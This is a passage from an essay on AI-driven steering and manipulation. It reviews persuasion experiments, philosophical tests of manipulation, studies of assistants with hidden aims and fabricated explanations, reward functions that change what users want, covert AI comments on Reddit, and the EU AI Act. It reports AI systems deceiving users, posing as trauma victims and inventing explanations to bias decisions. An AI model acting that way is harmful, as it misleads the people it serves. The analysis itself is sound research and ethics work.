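The site could also talk to programmers about the risks, and they would be free to argue back. In 2026, British experiments found that conversations with AI can change what people do as well as what they think.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 14,779 adults. An AI model talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. These conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with conversations about a neutral topic.

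Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI model or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

These effects are much larger than the 1.4 points that government nudges achieved, but the researchers paid people to take part. In ordinary life, most people would close the chat window. If a conversation gets an extra 20% of the people who have it to act, about 7% of the population would have to agree to talk to match the effect of a 1.4-point nudge that reached everyone. Steering therefore still has an advantage for large public goals, where a small effect on everyone is worthwhile and few people will spend ten minutes on the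 subject.

The effects of persuasion also fade. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. In the related experiments on policy views, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A single conversation might be enough to get someone to report a fault today, but a programmer's caution has to last for years. Repeated conversations might help, though these experiments didn't test them. Where the effects of steering have been measured, as with Pokémon Go, they also fade unless the new ranking or payment stays in place.

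Openness also doesn't guarantee that people act for good reasons. In the petition experiments, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the smallest gain in signatures, 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act gained 21.2 points, leading them from small commitments to larger ones gained 20.6, and letting the model combine all the methods gained 23.7. Planning helps people do what they already want to do, but a series of small commitments can lead them to do more than they otherwise would have. A safety agency that wanted people to act for good reasons would have to rule out some effective methods and accept a smaller effect.

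Hidden steering has little advantage over conversation for dangers that depend on a few people. An agency that can identify 100 people able to build a dangerous system can talk to each of them, and listen in case they know something it doesn't. The effect on petition signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, whereas a programmer determined to release a dangerous model opposes the goal of the steering. Neither a conversation nor a lower place in the search results is likely to stop that programmer, so the site would have to refuse the upload.

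## When steering counts as manipulation

If the site refuses a programmer's upload, the programmer knows what has happened and can complain, but a programmer whose model drops to the tenth page of the search results may never find out why. The ranking therefore looks more like manipulation than the refusal does, even though the refusal takes away more freedom. Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between open persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

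### Three tests

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. On their view, a manipulated person doesn't know what is affecting their choice and couldn't easily find out. A threat is therefore not manipulation, because the person threatened understands the situation and chooses the only acceptable option.

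Guilt trips are a problem for this test. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. His behaviour still seems manipulative, even though Janice can see exactly what he is doing.

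Klenk also objects that the test depends on luck. If a customer happens to see through a car salesman's trick, the trick doesn't count as manipulation under the test, even though the salesman did nothing differently. This objection is weaker than the one about the guilt trip, because a failed attempt at manipulation can be just as blameworthy as a successful one.

Klenk's own test depends on how the influencer chose the method. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows that person reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan carefully.

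Klenk's definition of manipulation covers a lot of harmless behaviour. Suppose a parent gets a two-year-old to put on a coat by making it a race. The parent chose the race because it works, and the child learns nothing about the cold. This counts as manipulation under the definition, and so does much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is often permissible. Anyone who uses the word only for wrongful influence therefore needs a further test to distinguish the parent from a con artist.

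In Robert Noggle's account, beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should fit what a person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulation is trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards, as the manipulator sees them. Someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour isn't manipulating anyone, because they think the rumour is true.

Klenk describes a case from Moti Gorin that challenges this test. A politician gives voters sound arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election. If lies worked better, she would lie. Every belief she produces is well founded, yet she seems manipulative. A defender of Noggle can reply that she has a manipulative character but hasn't yet manipulated anyone. That is a good answer to the question of whether she has wronged these voters, but it helps voters less in deciding whether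 to trust her next time.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers devised these tests mainly with human manipulators in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed the definitions to see what would apply to machines, and found that they depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its score in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's decision to everything it affects, then searching for a path to the score that runs through a person. In an engagement feed, one such path runs through the user's taste.

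A system may not act on such an incentive, and it can also manipulate people without having one. For example, a language model trained on novels may copy the lines of manipulative characters. Examining only the objective would miss this, so Carroll and colleagues recommend looking at the whole training process, including the data.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, a person who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, and one who knows and doesn't accept it is being coerced. This division doesn't fit Janice's case well, because she knew what her father was doing and could still have taken the trip.

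It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of. Most people who use X probably know that an algorithm ranks their feed, but few could say what the algorithm maximises. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer will suit every context.

Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about both the comparison and the values used to judge it. For example, registering people as organ donors unless they object may save lives, but it relies on inertia. Some researchers avoid having to judge harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that rule, a system that arranges maths exercises so that students learn faster would count as manipulative, even though it would be useless if it didn't influence them.

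Another approach is to ask people what influence they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and adjust its recommender to fit the answer. A platform could also ask users afterwards whether they approve of how it has changed them. Asking beforehand is more useful, because a system that has changed what people want may also have changed what they approve of. But the company would have to act on answers that could cost it money.

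### Intent in a system that may have none

Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a machine. The ambulance system that learned to empty the square may have nothing like a wish. But if we ignore intent, we may count flukes as manipulation, because a system still trying actions at random will sometimes do something covert and harmful and never repeat it.

Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the paper with Carroll, has proposed a definition of intent based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The ambulance system meets three of these conditions: it could have started no game, its cameras show the crowd, and a clear road raises its score. Foresight is harder to establish, because a system trained by trial and error may have learned which games to start without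 any internal prediction of what the crowd will do.

Inspectors can instead examine the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a simulation is changed so that free concerts draw the crowd away and games no longer do. If the system switches to concerts after further training, its choice of event depends on which one empties the square. This would show that the effect on the crowd was not a fluke, but it would not settle whether the system has a mind.

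Klenk's 2024 account replaces intent with function. A web page that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping subscribers, because that effect explains the page's design, whatever any single designer was thinking. On this account, emptying the square is part of the function of the ambulance system's games, whereas the games company emptied it by accident. Function therefore distinguishes the two cases without anyone having to know what a machine intended.

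An operator's intent can sometimes stand in for the system's. The program that won the Choice Engineering Competition was a short list of rules and couldn't intend anything, but the people who wrote it meant to bias choices. City hall is a less clear case because it wanted only faster ambulances. Marcia Baron argues that human manipulators need not know they are manipulating, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A city that receives a report on the emptied squares and leaves the system running unchanged could at least be accused of recklessness.

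An operator's intent can be enough to make a system's influence manipulative, but the absence of that intent does little to show that the influence isn't manipulative. A company that used the booking assistant from the simulated-user experiments might want only satisfied customers, but the assistant would still tell them that failed reservations had gone through. Carroll and colleagues add that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave unexpectedly.

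### When an open offer is wrong

The city's offer of five euros to leave the square passes all three philosophical tests. People can see it, it gives them a reason to go, and it leaves them with no false beliefs. It looks like ordinary trade. A hidden reward schedule also rewards people, but they never learn the terms, so they can't decide whether to accept them.

The political theorist Ruth Grant argues that incentives are a form of power as well as trade, and that an offer can be wrong even when both sides accept it freely. One concern is the offer's purpose. If the city pays people to leave so that a protest will look small on television, it misuses its budget even though everyone who takes the money has made a fair bargain.

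Another concern is the effect on character. Suppose the city starts paying stallholders two euros each time they help a neighbour set up. They may come to think of helping as a job and stop when the payments do. This prediction about behaviour will be true of some payments but not others. The city could test it by paying stallholders in one market for a month and then checking whether they keep helping once the payments end.

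The recipient's need also matters. Five euros is easy for most people to refuse, but not for someone who hasn't eaten. It is wrong to take advantage of such a need, for instance by paying poor people to take a risk that nobody else would accept at the price. But the need alone can't make an offer wrong, because withdrawing the five euros would leave the hungry person hungrier.

A learning system makes this easier. With enough records, it could learn that one person will leave the square for two euros because the rent is due, while another won't leave for less than eight. Both offers would be open, and both people would be better off accepting. But the system would still be paying people less because they are poor, and none of the three tests is designed to detect that.

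### When people enjoy it

Fun, like payment, gives people a reason of their own to do what the operator wants, so Grant's concerns carry over to it fairly well. A lantern game that thins out a dangerous crowd has a better purpose than one that breaks up a demonstration, though the players may enjoy both equally. Players with a long streak can come to feel obliged to keep playing. A teenager whose only friends are in the game is less free to stop than someone with other ways to spend the evening.

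A player may be used even if she enjoys the game. In the matchmaking example, the algorithm gave Carla a match she couldn't win because an easy victory would keep Ana playing. Carla might still have had a pleasant evening. That would be a benefit to her, but it wouldn't show that she would have agreed to lose for Ana's sake.

Using people isn't always wrong. A café uses its customers to make money, and they know it and come anyway. Using people becomes a problem when they would object if they knew what their fun was for. The city could test this by telling a few hundred players why the lanterns are where they are and counting how many stop playing. If hardly any stop, the secrecy was probably unnecessary, but if most do, the game depended on players not knowing.

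### The tests applied to five cases

The table applies the three tests to systems used by experimenters, companies or the imaginary city. Klenk discusses engagement feeds, but the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness (Susser and colleagues) | Indifference to giving reasons (Klenk) | Faulty attitudes (Noggle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reward schedule | Yes. People can't see the rewards they miss | Yes. The designer places rewards only for their effect | Yes. One option seems to pay more, and the designer knows that it doesn't |
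| Commons planner | Probably not. The rule is unexplained, but the payments are visible | Yes for the trained network, probably not for the published formula | No. Returning money really does help |
| Tie-changing bots | Partly. Most players took the bots for people, but could see why to drop a defector | Unclear. The offers pointed to a good reason, but the designers may have cared only that they worked | Only about who was making the offer |
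| Location game that empties a square | Partly. The purpose is hidden, but enjoying a game is hardly a weakness | Yes. The operator puts the attractions wherever they draw a crowd | No, if the game is as much fun as it looks |
| Engagement feed | Often. Users don't know what the ranking exploits | Yes. The ranking serves engagement, whatever reasons users have | Unclear. Some posts mislead, but the operator may have no view of them |

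The reward schedule counts as manipulation under all three tests, so the verdict hardly depends on which philosopher is right. The tests differ most on the location game, which is manipulation under Klenk's test but not under Noggle's. Under the hidden-influence test, the answer depends on whether keeping the purpose secret is enough without a weakness to exploit. A long streak would strengthen the case under that test by adding such a weakness.

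The tests also differ in what the city would have to change. If it put up a sign explaining what the lanterns were for, the influence would no longer be hidden. Klenk would still object if the city went on placing lanterns purely for their effect. To satisfy him, the city would have to choose a method because it showed people why they should leave, such as a display of how crowded the square was.

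Noggle's test is the most lenient, but it handles engagement feeds poorly. Under this test, influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the belief or desire it induces as faulty. A ranking algorithm doesn't regard anything as faulty, and its operator could avoid the charge by never looking at what the feed does to people. Klenk's test still covers that operator, since never looking is a clear case of indifference.

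Klenk's test is therefore the best one for deciding which learning systems to inspect, but it is too broad to be grounds for condemning them. The commons planner fails it in much the same way as the feed, although the planner left its players far better off. An inspector would still have to consider harm, purpose and secrecy before calling either of them wrong.

### Whether people notice

Under the hidden-influence test, much depends on whether people can tell that a system is steering them. Li and Yin studied this with AI advice in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Participants judged, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI model gave them its prediction and explained it with scores showing how much each fact, such as education or age, had counted.

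The researchers recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the advice and the explanation. They then used the network to invent explanations that would push people towards a chosen answer. The false scores in these explanations still had to support the AI model's actual prediction, so the advice and the explanation never openly contradicted each other. The method needed no access to the model that gave the advice, so anyone who controlled the display could use it.

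The aim of one experiment was to make people less fair, for instance by leading them to predict high incomes for men and low ones for women. In three of the four tasks, participants treated the groups significantly less equally, on one of two measures of fairness, than people who saw standard explanations. The aim of another experiment was to make people more accurate, and the invented explanations did so in three of the four tasks. Those participants made better decisions because of false information, so the method would be acceptable under a test based only on harm but not under Noggle's test.

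People rated the invented explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. They are probably right, but the study didn't ask participants whether they suspected anything. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't compare the two.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with one of three AI assistants. Some chose between products, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The first assistant tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Afterwards, some participants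 said without being asked that the assistant seemed to have motives of its own.

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Mentioned hidden motives, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional | Mentioned hidden motives, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% or 35.8% | 0% | 12.8% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% or 62.3% | 13.2% | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 41.5% | 9.7% |

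(Where the table gives two figures, the paper's results section has the lower one and its abstract the higher. The effect is large on either.)

The list of tactics did not make the assistant more effective at getting people to make harmful choices. In the financial decisions, more people mentioned hidden motives when the assistant had the tactics, though most of them did not. In the emotional decisions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant described it as helpful.

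These figures probably understate how many people were suspicious, because some may have had doubts and not mentioned them. Asking directly would overstate the number, since, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether a system influenced them. A better study would ask everyone, including those with the neutral assistant, and subtract the rate of yes answers in that neutral group. It would also check whether the people who noticed were the ones who resisted, which group totals can't show. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions, so their participants had little reason to be on guard.

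Both experiments involved advice, which is openly an attempt to influence a decision. People have less reason to suspect a reward schedule or a well-placed lantern, so they may notice its influence even less often, though neither study tested this.

### Power over a population

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that looking for wronged individuals can miss the main problem. They doubt that online advertising and recommendations have much effect on most individuals. But a system with a small chance of changing each person's behaviour can reliably change the behaviour of a large group. They call this stochastic manipulation.

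Suppose a million people vote, and one candidate is set to win by 502,000 votes to 498,000. A platform moves 5,000 votes to the other candidate, who wins by 503,000 to 497,000. On average, each voter had a one in 200 chance of being moved, and a single changed vote would have made no difference. Benn and Lazar think that an attempt with so little chance of success shows each person less disrespect than one that is sure to work. No voter has a large complaint, even though the platform decided who won the election.

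They therefore think the main wrong is the power the system gives its operator. That power exists even when the operator doesn't use it or uses it well. If a city can empty any square by starting a game, residents depend on the city's goodwill. The commons planner did well on two of the three tests but raises the same concern, because whoever sets its objective decides how each person's income depends on their behaviour.

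The power to steer people can also do damage when the steering fails. If people believe that an algorithm controls their neighbours' opinions, they have less reason to argue with those neighbours or to accept losing a vote to them. Only the company knows how well its system works, so outsiders can't easily show that the fear is exaggerated.

Benn and Lazar object to a few people holding power over whole populations without the public's authority. A critic could answer that tax offices and newspapers also influence whole populations, and few people want to abolish them. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to all such power, but it has less force against Benn and Lazar's narrower objection. Unlike voters, who know the tax rates and can remove the government that sets them, users of a platform usually don't know its objective and can't vote out its owners.

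If the structural objection is right, an operator can't answer it by making each act of steering gentler or more honest. The owner of a fully transparent feed with a billion users would still decide what they see first. A remedy would have to limit the owner's control, for example by letting users choose among rival ranking systems or by giving an outside body the right to change the feed's objective.

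## Whether a population can consent

A patient's consent makes it acceptable for a surgeon to cut her open. If residents could likewise consent to being steered, the city would have a good answer to most charges of manipulation.

A patient's consent to surgery counts only if the surgeon has told her what the operation involves, she has understood it, and she is free to refuse. All three conditions are hard to meet for a whole population. Suppose a city trains a system to spread out traffic by adjusting traffic lights and route suggestions. The city can post a notice, but few drivers will read it. Those who do will learn little beyond the system's objective, because even its engineers can't fully explain why it holds one driver at a red light and not another. Drivers also can't really refuse, because even if they delete the navigation app, they still need roads where the system controls the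 lights. Similarly, people who dislike how algorithms set pay still need a job.

People who opt out are still affected by those who don't. Suppose a city's navigation app diverts 400 cars an hour from the main road into a side street. A woman who lives there has never installed the app, but she still gets the extra traffic. To respect her refusal fully, the city would have to stop steering the drivers who agreed. If everyone affected has to consent, any one resident can veto the whole scheme.

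### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

Telling people about steering might also stop it from working. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", although he also thought that people should be able to uncover them. If nudges do work best when people are unaware of them, an operator has to choose between informing people and influencing them.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, that tested nudges with and without a message disclosing them. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on people's attitudes, such as whether they felt the nudge threatened their freedom.

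The small advantage of disclosed nudges may not be real. When Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that also had a group with no nudge, they found no significant difference between disclosed and covert nudges. Two corrections for publication bias moved the main estimate to just below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Some of the disclosure messages also asked participants to help the researchers, which gave them an extra reason to comply. The safer conclusion is that disclosure doesn't usually stop a nudge from working. A review by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Social Norms and Behavioral Dynamics supports this, finding that disclosure helped in 38% of 87 tests and made no difference in 60%.

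This evidence covers a narrow range of steering. About 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues pooled came from default settings. Nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory, with little at stake. The only two field results concerned food, and disclosure made almost no difference in them (0.02).

Defaults may also keep working after they are disclosed, because someone who knows that the city ticked a box for them still has to make the effort to untick it. This reason doesn't apply to other methods. The city could probably disclose its defaults and payment rules without losing much of their effect, but not a hidden reward schedule, because people who knew about the schedule could check the other option.

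### Substitutes for individual consent

Online services usually rely on their terms of service to obtain consent. Fiske and Hauser's *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data* describes such agreements as "typically unread". People who click "agree" without reading lack the information and understanding that consent requires. They also may not be free to refuse if their friends or employer use the service.

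An easy opt-out is better, but most people leave settings as they find them, which is why defaults work. Suppose 95% of residents keep route suggestions when they start switched on, but only 40% turn them on when they start switched off. The city can't claim that the other 55% agreed, because whether they used the suggestions depended on the default. It could measure this gap by randomly assigning residents to the two defaults. Even a perfect opt-out would not help the woman on the side street.

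Thaler and Sunstein instead recommend the publicity principle, which they take from the political philosopher John Rawls. A government should use only methods that it would be able and willing to defend openly to its citizens. This rules out hiding vouchers so that residents will misjudge where they are, since no mayor would want to announce that the city does this. The principle also works where nobody can opt out. Its weakness is that operators apply it to themselves, and people tend to find their own reasons convincing. Bovens sets a stricter standard, that anyone who wants to detect a nudge should be able to. By that standard, being ready to explain the lantern game isn't enough if players can't find out that it steers them.

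Hypothetical consent means what people would agree to if someone informed them and asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient because they can't ask her, but a city can ask its residents. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract doesn't bind people as a real one does.

Hypothetical consent is more useful as a reason to stop than as a reason to go ahead. The city could explain its traffic system to 500 randomly chosen residents and drop the plan if most of them objected. If 80% approved, the city would have good evidence that most residents would approve too, but also that about a fifth would refuse.

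### Voting and outvoted minorities

A group can also authorise steering through its own decision procedure. Research ethics requires something similar. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that researchers who study a community need permission from its authority, as they would from a school's administration. She treats this as separate from asking the participants, so in research it supplements individual consent. A traffic system may have to rely on the group's permission alone.

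A vote suits shared effects because it gives the woman on the side street the same say as each driver. Voters need to know what they are approving, so published rules, like the formula for the common pool, are better suited to a vote. Training a planner to win votes, as with Democratic AI, does not replace this approval.

If 60% vote for the traffic system, the city will still steer the 40% who refused. The right to refuse exists partly to protect people from others who think they know what is best for them. A majority can't enrol a minority in a drug trial, so it may seem that a majority can't enrol them in a steering system either.

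Defenders of the vote can reply that a traffic system is more like a speed limit than a drug trial. The city can't give every resident a separate traffic plan, and leaving the roads alone imposes that result on residents who wanted a change. People who lose a vote on a speed limit can reasonably accept it because they had an equal say, know the rule and can campaign to repeal it.

This reply is convincing only for some kinds of steering. It doesn't cover messages about exercise, because the city can send those only to the people who want them. It also fails if the same minority always bears the burden, for example because the majority sends every diverted car down one street. And it is weak for a news feed, which can influence how people vote on whether to keep it. The city could limit that danger by making the authorisation expire and switching the feed's ranking off for some months before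 the next vote. The experiment on X suggests that even this might not undo the feed's influence on voters.

### When steering changes what people want

Steering can also change people's wishes so that they approve of it afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. The usual model of reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions that change them and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for anything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes

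R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. The same event can now earn different rewards depending on θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

Suppose Nora spends her free evenings practising the piano. A games company can leave her alone or draw her into a game, and one season of playing will change what she wants. By her original wishes, a season of practice is worth 10 and a season of play is worth 2. By her changed wishes, practice is worth 3 and play is worth 15. The table adds up the value of two seasons.

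| Wishes used to judge | Leave her alone | Steer her | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wishes | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Leave her alone |
| Changed wishes | 3 + 3 = 6 | 15 + 15 = 30 | Steer her |
| Whichever wishes she ends up with | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 + 15 = 30 | Steer her |
| Her wishes in each season | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2 + 15 = 17 | Leave her alone |

Nora's original and changed wishes lead to opposite conclusions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no course of action is best according to every set of wishes the person could come to have.

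Asking Nora afterwards won't resolve the conflict, because she will be glad she practised if the company leaves her alone and glad she played if it steers her. Her approval is therefore not evidence that steering was right. Yet a company that trained its system on final approval would steer her, because steering scores 30 and leaving her alone scores 20. Carroll and colleagues see a similar objective in the usual way of training chatbots, where people compare replies after reading them.

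Judging each season by Nora's wishes at the time seems fairer, and over two seasons it protects her from steering. But over three seasons, steering scores higher, with 2 + 15 + 15 = 32 against 30. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-term engagement use this standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A system that always followed people's original wishes could trap them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. If he already believed them when the system learned his wishes, it would keep showing them to him and pull him back whenever he began to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would keep him writing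 poetry even though it made him unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Their most careful proposal lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wishes the person could come to have. This protects Nora, because by her original wishes steering scores 4 and doing nothing scores 20. But the rule has the same drawback as requiring consent from every resident. A single possible set of wishes can rule out a change that is better by all the others, so the system may never be able to act.

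We can't decide from the numbers alone which wishes to trust. Suppose a system draws a bored gamer into playing the piano. The table could be the same with the two activities swapped, but many people would now trust the changed wishes. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case.

Consent beforehand can help justify an attempt to change someone, even when their approval of the result can't. If Nora hires a piano teacher to make her love practising, she has agreed to an attempt to change her in a way she chose, and she can stop the lessons. The games company never asked for her agreement. Her prior consent wouldn't have proved that the change would be good for her, but it would at least have come from wishes the company hadn't yet altered.

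### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. A system would try to increase a person's well-being, as far as it could estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
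- The person must endorse the course of events at the end.
- It may shift the person's preferences only by a limited amount.
- It must not worsen factual errors that affect those preferences.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The endorsement constraint wouldn't protect Nora, because Kanwal and Tran apply it to the preferences a person has at the end. If the game left her beliefs accurate and her goals in harmony, most of the protection would have to come from the limit on shifting preferences:

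Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Here Δ(t) is the gap between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under some baseline, such as no intervention. B is the most these gaps may add up to over time, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap, however slowly it opens. The budget also counts a lasting change again in every period. If the system shifts a taste by 2 points for 50 weeks, it uses 100 points, the same as a 20-point obsession that passes after 5 weeks. And because the formula compares average preferences, a system that was equally likely to push someone's politics 20 points left or 20 points right could appear to have no influence. These faults look fixable. For instance, the speed of change could be limited by comparing each week's preferences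 with the previous week's.

Deciding who should set the limits is harder. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the size of the budget or how to measure preferences, and they report no experiments. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction, and that the problem gets harder when people influence one another. A company that chose its own budget would be consenting on its users' behalf. Users could instead vote on the budget, preferably before the system begins to change what they want.

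### Research without consent

Researchers have twice caused a public outcry by steering people online without asking them. The first outcry followed Facebook's emotion experiment, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main complaints were that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that the study had received no meaningful outside ethical review. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that Facebook and the lead author apologised.

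The journal did not retract the paper, but it published a statement of concern. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human participants, did not apply when Facebook collected the data, because Facebook is a private company. The rule also did not stop the researchers from using the data afterwards.

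The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) points out that there would have been no controversy if Facebook had run the test only for its own use. Critics who blame only published experiments give companies a reason to keep their results secret. This is a fair criticism of the outcry, but it is a better argument for reviewing companies' internal tests than for excusing the published one, because users would have been steered in the same way whether or not the results were published.

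The second dispute concerned r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. To personalise the arguments, they also used a model to guess users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that about 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which an AI model can't have had. The forum's moderators reported that the AI had posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*).

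Hurst would allow a study without prior consent only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the study. The researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She thinks the fake trauma counsellor probably meant the Zurich study was not low-risk, and that the researchers needed the moderators' permission.

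The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum. That reply is only partly convincing, because a copy can't show whether an argument changes someone's mind in a live discussion. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers who knew that some comments would come from an AI model, without telling them which ones.

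The case also shows the weakness of the publicity principle, which is that an operator can be willing to defend a method that the people affected would reject. After the experiment, the researchers defended their method to the moderators, arguing that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators said they would have refused if asked.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee. After the moderators complained, the committee told them that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, and promised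 stricter reviews and coordination with communities before future experiments. It said it could not stop publication, and the university judged the risks too small to justify suppressing the results. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Reddit banned the accounts used in the study.

The university weighed the risk of trauma to individuals, whereas the moderators also objected to the damage to a forum that people visit to talk to other people. Individual consent could not have prevented all of that damage, because even if everyone who received an AI comment had agreed to it, other readers would still have had reason to wonder which accounts were human.

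Hurst's conditions also rely on an experiment ending, so that researchers can tell people what they did. A city's traffic system or a company's feed may run for decades and never reach that point. An authorisation that expired every two years would create an occasion to tell people, if the operator had to report what it had changed before asking to continue.

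## What the law forbids

Most laws that bear on steering forbid certain methods, certain harms or a combination of the two, regardless of whether the population has agreed to be steered. The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit ban, which applies only where there is both a forbidden method and serious harm.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that distort behaviour by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, under the same condition. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies.

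The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025, but none appears to have announced a fine under either ban. The fullest guide to what the bans mean is therefore the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), although only the courts can interpret the bans definitively.

### The conditions of the ban

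The ban covers only AI systems, and the Act's preamble leaves out software that merely follows rules people wrote. The hand-written program that won the Choice Engineering Competition would therefore probably escape, while Dezfouli and colleagues' trained system, which had a similar effect, would probably count as AI. (The Act exempts scientific research, but a shop that used the trained system couldn't rely on that.)

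The system must also use a forbidden technique. Subliminal techniques work without people's awareness, for example through images that flash past too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, usually by exploiting a bias or a weakness. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. Consent can matter, however. For example, the European Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if its users knew about them and freely chose the course.

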